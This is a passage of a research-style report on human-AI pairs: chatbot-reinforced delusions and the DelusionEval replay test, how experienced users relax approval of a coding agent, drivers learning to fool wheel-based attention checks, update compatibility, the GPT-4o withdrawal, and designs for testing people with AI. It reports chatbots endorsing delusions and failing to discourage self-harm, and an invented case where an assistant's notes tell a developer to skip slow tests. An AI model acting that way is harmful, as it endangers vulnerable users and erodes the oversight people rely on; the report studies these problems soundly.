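Chatbots can also change people's beliefs in either direction. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who already believed a conspiracy theory talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while a control group's fell by 1.4 points. However, a single written message in the same study lowered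 belief by almost 12 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on a back-and-forth conversation. Neither study involved delusions.

Mehta and colleagues studied real delusions but did not run an experiment. They tested whether one event helps to predict another, and a third factor could produce the same pattern. In a developing manic episode, for example, a user might sleep less, write longer messages and steer the conversation towards grand themes. The chatbot might take up those themes before the user clearly states a delusion. Its messages would then predict the delusion without having caused it. The statistical model accounts for stable differences between people, but not for an illness that gets worse over several weeks.

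The sample is also highly selected. All 19 people took part because they or others thought that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The data therefore can't show how often long conversations lead to delusions, or whether chatbots have less influence on people who change their minds in time.

Hospital records avoid this kind of self-selection. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre and found 28 (0.013 percent) whose chatbot use had made psychosis worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

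This seems to favour the view that the illness usually comes first. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, when it is hard to tell whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues also had a category for patients who had developed a harmful story with a chatbot through repeated dialogue, which is close to the feedback loop, but they put nobody in it. Clinical notes may lack the detail needed to identify such cases, and Bergson and colleagues call for future studies that include chat logs. The true number of patients could also be higher, because a search of notes finds only the chatbot use that staff wrote down.

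### Where a developer can intervene

If Mehta and colleagues' estimates are roughly right, the harm requires both the person and the chatbot. The person usually causes the sharp increases in delusional content, and part of the harm is what the person comes to believe. But the most persistent influence is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. A developer can change how a model responds to its own mistakes without changing its users. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

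*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It uses 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals. At each user message, the researchers gave a different model the transcript up to that point and scored its next reply. The transcript included the original chatbot's replies, which were often delusional, as if the new model had written them.

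| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---:|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The original figure is high partly because the researchers picked passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly, so the repeat test of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, still did much better than GPT-4o did in that test. But the improvement wasn't steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

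These differences are good evidence for the view that safety belongs to the model, because the users' messages were identical and only the model changed. But the score also depended on how much of the conversation the model received, which a test that starts with an empty conversation would miss. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent once the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

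DelusionEval also never passed a model's new reply back to a person, so it couldn't show whether a better reply would have changed the user's mind. Mehta and colleagues note that directly contradicting a delusion often fails, but they did not measure the effect of refusals or corrections. Carlbring and Andersson suggest that a chatbot should acknowledge the user's distress without endorsing the belief, offer other explanations and encourage the user to seek help from people. Developers can train a model to do this, but they still need to test with users whether it shortens a spiral.

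The remedy also has to work despite what users do. Starting a new conversation removes the chatbot's earlier replies, and with them the most persistent influence in Mehta and colleagues' model. But that would not have been enough for the participant who pasted the ritual message into each new conversation. To interrupt that spiral, the chatbot would have had to refuse the persona even when the user supplied it again.

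## How does experience change the way people supervise an AI system?

The hypothetical developer in the first section read every line of code in the second month but only skimmed it by the fourth. Usage records from a coding agent and footage from in-car cameras give some evidence of whether real people change in the same way. This evidence also helps explain why a better model can make an experienced user's results worse.

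### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can turn these requests off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and they can interrupt it at any time.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 percent of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

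Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This fits figures from Anthropic's own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the agent needed less correction, it was reasonable to watch it less closely.

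The other reading is that people get tired of checking. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests. A high rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, but users who approve nearly everything also have little reason to read the next request. The programmer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. On this view, many users were barely supervising the agent even when they were new, and auto-approve only makes that visible.

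The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because a user who has turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting. Suppose people interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when they don't, and these rates don't change. If all sessions are equally long, moving from 20 to 40 percent auto-approved sessions would by itself raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent. This example assumes a very large gap between the two rates, so the shift to auto-approval probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

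Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user already had enough help.

Finally, the new and experienced users may be different kinds of people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching that number.

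### Which data would settle it?

A count of interruptions leaves out the mistakes that nobody stopped. In this invented example, the agent makes ten harmful mistakes in every 100 turns:

| | New user | Experienced user with better aim | Experienced user who pays less attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Mistakes stopped by refusing approval | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistakes stopped by interrupting | 3 | 7 | 2 |
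| Mistakes that get through | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The two experienced users look identical in Anthropic's figures, but one misses as few mistakes as the new user and the other misses almost three times as many. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to follow the same people over time and record how many mistakes they miss on tasks of similar difficulty. It would also help to record whether they interrupt before or after damage occurs, and whether they watch risky actions more closely than harmless ones. Randomly assigning people to approve each step or not would show the effect of the approval setting itself.

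The agent may also have taken over some of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not ask at the right moments. A user who has learned to wait for these questions depends on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, so an update that made it ask less often would weaken a check the user relies on.

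Later figures on auto-approval may be hard to compare with these because of a newer setting, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who select it no longer approve actions themselves, but a separate classifier looks for destructive actions before each step. In its February study, Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and says that tests before release can't fully characterise it.

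### Experts get more from each instruction

Familiarity with a tool differs from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied knowledge of the task, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

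The model also rated each user's expertise at the task. For example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles the end of the month.

| | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
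| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Verified success means the model rated the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough for most purposes.

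The gap in actions per prompt is partly due to the work experts choose. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions per prompt. That compounds to about 41 percent over four steps, compared with a raw increase of 140 percent, from 5 to 12 actions.

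The success rates already compare similar work, but they have another weakness because the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify. A user who tells the agent to run the tests therefore looks more expert and is also more likely to end up with a passing test, which counts as verified success. The rate of at least partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, still rose from 77 percent for novices to 91 or 92 percent for intermediate users and above. But a model also judged partial success from the same transcripts, and some users may have looked less competent because their sessions went badly.

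Anthropic was also studying its own product, had no record of whether people later used the code, and observed users without assigning them to groups. The results fit the idea that knowledgeable users direct and correct an agent better, but they can't show that teaching novices the subject would double their success rate.

### How drivers learn a car's warnings

Studies of driver assistance can measure attention more directly, because cameras record the driver's hands and eyes. In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, and researchers at MIT have studied people who drove such cars for four weeks.

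*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot. The car used small turning forces on the wheel to infer that the driver was holding it. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

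| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Silent reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The video suggests that drivers had not become more attentive, even though escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had learned how long they could do something else before the car escalated its warnings.

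In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, institute president David Harkey says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. Some drivers nudged it with a knee. The sensor also failed to detect some hands that were on the wheel, and about half of the silent reminders went to drivers who already had a hand there.

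The study is small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers examined behaviour only in the seconds around each reminder and didn't measure crash risk. Still, the drivers responded to the design of the warnings, so a carmaker could probably change their behaviour by having the car monitor their eyes or react sooner. Mueller and colleagues think earlier and faster warnings might leave drivers fewer chances to disengage.

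Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 drivers of Volvos with a similar system called Pilot Assist. They measured the share of highway driving time that drivers spent on activities such as eating or handling a phone.

| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
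| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. The increase was statistically significant only in group B, whose last figure comes from 0.6 hours of driving. Group C was highly distracted from the start. Its members had newer software and a training session that stressed the system's benefits, and they drove about twice as much, so the reason can't be determined from this study.

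Other research is mixed. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers with more trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that drivers had a higher mental workload when using partial automation in its experimental sessions, which may mean they were paying more attention. It tested them before and after six to eight weeks with the car, and the effect of practice depended on the type of road. Drivers may also watch more carefully in a test than on an ordinary commute.

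### When checking less makes sense

Relying more on an AI assistant as one gains experience with it can be reasonable rather than complacent. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error, while a missed error wastes an hour. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one answer in 30 is wrong. A user who has seen the error rate fall from 10 to 2 percent is right to stop checking, because unchecked errors now waste an average of 1.2 minutes per answer, less than the time a check takes.

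But this user also stops finding out how often the assistant is wrong. If the error rate goes back up to 10 percent, the user will lose six minutes per answer to unchecked errors but may not notice the change. Similarly, a driver who looks away because assisted steering has worked for weeks is less likely to see it begin to drift.

A user can spend less effort on supervision by checking only the kinds of answer the assistant tends to get wrong. That works well as long as the assistant keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, but an update can change them.

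### A better model and a worse team

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to people's mental models, proposing that an update to an AI system should remain compatible with what users have learned about it. In the paper's example, a doctor learns over a year that she can trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know.

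In an online game designed to test this, players inspected 150 objects with an AI assistant called Marvin, which labelled each one defective or not. A player could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer, which left a net reward of zero. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time. Its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square, so players could learn when to distrust it even though they couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves.

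After 75 objects, some players received a version that was right 85 percent of the time. Teams did better if the update made no new errors, for example by failing only on small blue squares. If it failed on different objects, they did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80 percent, because players had to learn its new weaknesses.

Under the game's rewards, a player who knows exactly where the first version fails accepts the other 80 labels in every 100 and earns 3.20 dollars. If the new version is right on all the old trouble spots but wrong on 15 objects whose labels the player has learned to trust, a player who hasn't noticed still accepts 80 labels, 15 of them wrong, and earns only 20 cents. Someone who had never used Marvin and simply accepted every label would earn a dollar, so the experienced player does worse than a newcomer until they relearn where Marvin fails.

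The players learned the result of every decision immediately, so their performance stabilised again within the game. A doctor's performance could take much longer to stabilise if she doesn't hear what happened to her patients.

### Measuring and reducing new errors

Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score compares an old model, h₁, with its replacement, h₂:

C(h₁, h₂) = number of cases both get right / number of cases h₁ gets right

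If the old model is right on 80 cases in 100 and the new one is right on 85, the score depends on which cases the new one gets wrong. The score is 1 if the new model is right on all 80 cases the old one got right, and 65/80, or 0.81, if all 15 of its errors fall on those cases.

Ordinary training ignores the difference because it is based only on how often the new model is wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained another on 5,000. The second was better overall, but its compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning it was wrong on 60 percent of the cases the first had got right.

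Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, L:

L_c = L + λD

Dissonance, D, is the new model's loss on cases the old model got right and is zero on all other cases. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. If λ is 1, errors on cases the old model got right count double. Suppose each error adds 1 to the loss before the penalty. An update that repeats 15 of the old model's errors then scores 15, while one that makes 15 new errors scores 30, so training favors the first.

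A penalty can also favor a less accurate update. With the same λ, an update that repeats the old model's 20 errors scores 20, while one that makes only 11 errors, all new, scores 22 and loses, because lower is better. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a large loss.

The score requires no data about users, so a developer can protect experienced users by comparing two models on a fixed set of cases. This supports placing safety in the model. But the score gives equal weight to every case the old model got right, including those where a user never trusted it. Bansal and colleagues also define a local version that counts only the cases where a particular user trusted the old model. This version comes closer to measuring the disruption to one pair, but a developer would have to know that user's mental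 model.

Researchers now often call the new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score. As its title indicates, no single warning sign predicts these errors in every setting. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to prevent them in classifiers that learn new categories. Its method preserves the margin by which the model favours the right answer in the old categories.

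Current language models still have the problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one set of instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7 percent of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. Its compatibility score was therefore 0.943, much better than the hospital model's. Someone who had stopped checking the cases that version 3.1 handled well could still miss about 57 new errors in every thousand of those cases.

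### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Chatbot users also learn things about a model that no list of right and wrong answers captures, such as how it responds to a half-formed idea. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

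*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described relying on the model for work, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks, working out how to prompt it and building routines around its output. They complained that the replacement made this effort worthless. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they don't show how common the experience was.

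In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts over eight months and concluded that a model's technical successor doesn't necessarily replace it for its users. The study also describes a change that was harder to notice, in which ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI confirmed this in September 2025. What a user had learned about GPT-4o might then stop applying halfway through a conversation.

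When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, it acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes people on free plans, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among users who could select it was higher.

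It is less clear whether the newer models were colder. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. Their company's automated scoring tool gave all three models between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10 for empathy. Scores for recognising crises rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In early messages of a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

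The protesters' loss may still have been real. The scripted users had no history with any of the models, so the test left out the prompts, habits and expectations that real users had built around GPT-4o. But the test suggests that keeping a familiar model can make users less safe. GPT-4o also endorsed delusions more often than GPT-5.4 in the replayed conversations described in the previous section. If a developer kept every old model to protect users' habits, some users would remain exposed to those models' worst failures.

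Some users tried to avoid the change by making their own substitutes for GPT-4o before it was withdrawn (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI offers organisations temporary access to selected older models while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). During that time, a team can give both versions the same tasks to find where the new one fails before relying on it.

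Individual users rarely have time for such comparisons, and what they learn may soon be out of date. OpenAI said it had improved GPT-5.1, among other models, in response to GPT-4o's users. It later withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

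## How can a human-AI pair be tested?

Most users depend on developers and researchers to test AI models, and most of those tests leave the user out. For example, a developer can test a medical chatbot with exam questions or a complete description of a case, but a patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the answer.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with and without users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly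 assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

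### Where the exchange broke down

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by 26 points between the direct test and the conversation, and by at least another 34 before the final answer. The first drop happened partly because users left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. The models also made mistakes. Two users described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

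The second drop happened because users had to choose between suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7 percent were correct, so users chose only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

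All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better too. Each participant handled at most two scenarios, so the experiment measured first encounters rather than habits.

### When does a pair beat the better partner?

The medical result fits a wider pattern. A September 2026 review by Moghaddam and Alipour cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision.

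It can be hard for a human-AI pair to make better decisions than the AI alone. Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A user who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. To do better, the user must fix more errors than they introduce, although the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one. A user who fixes four errors but introduces seven ends up with 87 right answers.

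Expertise and timing both affect this balance. Moghaddam and Alipour also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which pairs essentially never achieved full complementarity. Clinicians did better when they worked with the AI's advice from the start than when they received it after making their own assessment. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from advice that came afterwards.

A human-AI pair can do better than either party alone when each lacks something the other has. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to 45 experienced programmers and five language models. The models alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, programmers alone solved 18.89 percent, and programmers with AI solved 31.11 percent. This is clear complementarity, but the researchers designed the tasks to produce it. They included vague requirements and diagrams to make the tasks hard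 for the models, and tedious work to slow down the programmers. They accepted a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5 percent of the examples and every other model they checked solved at most 10 percent.

The experiment therefore shows that complementarity is possible, but not how common it is in everyday programming. Tasks from real work would be better evidence of how common it is. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 completed jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Freelancers in the relevant field break each job into 5 to 20 requirements, then use this list to grade work done by AI alone and by AI with human help. But the jobs are deliberately simple and well defined, which may favour the AI working alone.

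### Trials that test for misuse

AI companies and governments already consider tests of human-AI pairs when assessing the risk of misuse. An uplift trial compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that these trials measure the joint performance of person and AI and are increasingly used in deployment decisions.

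Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as without them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The benefit was much less clear in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices worked on hands-on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. Half could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. Of the participants with models, 5.2 percent completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, which is not a significant difference.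 Those with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, though. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that trials don't always find.

In both the medical study and the computer-based biology study, tests of the model alone overestimated what ordinary people would achieve with it. Such an overestimate makes a model look more helpful for medical advice than it is, and more dangerous in the hands of novices. The second error is on the cautious side, so a developer has some reason to rely on model-only tests to rule out misuse by novices. Relying on them is less safe with skilled users, who may achieve things with a model that neither could do alone, as the programmers in *CentaurEval* did.

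A trial of pairs can also leave it unclear which party failed, unless researchers have a record of what each did. The low completion rate in the laboratory could have meant that novices lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having got one planning step right, but only 29 had used a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 went on to succeed. The models had often given bad advice at this step. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial's result may not apply to them.

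### Crossing users with models

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing human-AI pairs should become standard. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that only compare AI with people encourage systems that replace people. Such benchmarks also don't measure useful abilities such as asking a good question. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep tests of models alone. As a first step, they suggest giving real software problems to programmers alone, to an AI alone, and to programmers working with an AI, either at the same time or in turns.

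Such a test can show whether a pair does better than either member alone. To learn whether one model is safer than another for everyone or only for some users, a tester needs a crossed design, in which each kind of user works with each model. The two invented assistants from earlier in the report illustrate the analysis. Per 100 decisions, assistant A caused 1 harm with careful users and 9 with trusting users, while assistant B caused 4 with careful users and 5 with trusting users.

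The average of these four numbers is 4.75. A's own average is 5 and B's is 4.5, so the choice of model moves the result by 0.25 either way. Careful users average 2.5 harms and trusting users 7, so the type of user moves it by 2.25 either way. For A with careful users, these effects together predict

4.75 + 0.25 − 2.25 = 2.75

The actual figure is 1. The remaining difference, −1.75, is the interaction, the part that depends on the particular combination of user and model.

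| Pair | Average | Model effect | User effect | Interaction | Harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, careful user | 4.75 | +0.25 | −2.25 | −1.75 | 1 |
| A, trusting user | 4.75 | +0.25 | +2.25 | +1.75 | 9 |
| B, careful user | 4.75 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +1.75 | 4 |
| B, trusting user | 4.75 | −0.25 | +2.25 | −1.75 | 5 |

The interaction is seven times as large as the model effect. If a company tests both assistants only with careful experts, adding test questions will only measure more precisely that A causes 3 fewer harms than the other assistant with those users. It won't reveal that A causes 4 more with trusting users. A fixed script that imitates a careful user would have the same problem.

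If the interaction were zero, B would cause 0.5 fewer harms than A with every user. A test without real users could then rank the two correctly, even if its count of harms was wrong. A larger interaction therefore makes it harder to compare models without specifying who will use them. The model effect also depends on the mix of users, and these figures weight both kinds equally.

In such a trial, researchers should classify people before they use either assistant, because using one may make some of them more trusting. One way is to count how many planted mistakes each person catches in a practice task. Habits can also carry over from one assistant to the next, so researchers could have half the people start with A and half with B and check whether the order matters. Alternatively, they could recruit more people and give each person only one assistant.

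The number of people required depends on which effect the test needs to detect. If one person in each of the four combinations makes 100 decisions, chance will typically shift each estimated effect by about 1. With 25 people in each combination, the typical error falls to about 0.2. The interaction of 1.75 would then be clear, but the model effect of 0.25 would still be uncertain. Real users within each group would also differ from one another, so a trial with them would need more people.

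### Starting and stopping at different times

A careful user may become a trusting one during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose comparing people who have had different amounts of experience with the algorithm at the same point in time. In this invented example, doctors diagnose patients in the twelfth week of a trial:

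| Doctor's experience with the assistant | Correct diagnoses in week 12 |
|---|---:|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Gets it for the first time this week | 80% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 74% |
| Had it since week 1 but loses it this week | 64% |

The immediate effect of the assistant is 80 − 70, or 10 points. The habituation effect, the change due to repeated use, is 74 − 80, or −6. Together they give the global effect of 4 points, which is what a hospital would gain by week 12 if every doctor used the assistant throughout. The skilling effect compares doctors who lose the assistant with those who never had it. Here it is 64 − 70, or −6, so the doctors have become worse at diagnosing without help.

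A one-day test would measure the 10-point gain but miss the later decline. A long trial that only compared doctors who always had the assistant with doctors who never did would measure a 4-point gain, but it would not show that the benefit had once been larger or that the doctors using the assistant had lost skill. The assistant seems to add 10 points compared with what the same doctors can now do alone, but 6 of those points only make up for skill they have lost.

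If an assistant helps at first but less after repeated use, as here, Wang and Baiocchi suggest retraining doctors regularly or showing them advice only where it is most useful. If the assistant is harmful at first and helpful later, they suggest letting doctors practise with it before they treat patients. They also recommend interviewing the doctors, because the same numbers could result from accepting bad advice or from ignoring good advice.

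One trial design measures all four effects by dividing people into groups that always have the assistant, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. With five periods, this design needs ten groups. Many researchers use a simpler design that randomly shows or hides the advice for each decision. But a doctor who sees advice on half the cases may carry habits from those cases into the rest, which would bias the comparison.

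### Has the user changed, or the system?

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. That isn't true of an assistant that saves notes about its user, so researchers also need a way to separate the user's changes from the system's. They could swap accounts after six months, giving new users a copy of an old account and experienced users a fresh one. Suppose this produces the following numbers of missed faults per 100 code changes:

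| | Fresh account | Account with six months of notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| New user | 2 | 4 |
| Experienced user | 3 | 9 |

The notes add 2 missed faults for a new user, and the user's experience adds 1 with a fresh account. If these effects added up, an experienced user with an old account would miss 5 faults. Such a user actually misses 9, so the combination accounts for the other 4. The developer in the first section had this problem because the assistant's notes included an instruction to skip the slow tests just when the developer had stopped reading the code closely.

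### What to record over many sessions

Few researchers collect the data for such comparisons. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 7 had adaptation on both sides and 23 had none. Only 11 followed people beyond a single episode. The review sets minimum requirements for a benchmark of pairs. The same partners must work together repeatedly, and each time the tester must compare the pair with the better partner working alone. The tester must also track how appropriate the user's reliance is over time, not just measure it once at the end. For groups, the tester must track the state of the group as well as each member's results.

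Reliance should be measured separately for right and wrong answers, because users can accept both. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 answers in 100. In the first session, a user accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. By the twentieth session, these figures have risen to 90 and 60 percent. The user now accepts 6 errors in every 100 answers, up from 3, but the rise in overall acceptance from 75 to 87 percent could look like growing trust in a good assistant.

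The review's requirements would reveal this over-reliance but could miss a loss of skill like the doctors'. Researchers can check for such a loss by having people do some tasks without the assistant. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people on a separate set of problems, without help, before and after they work with the AI.

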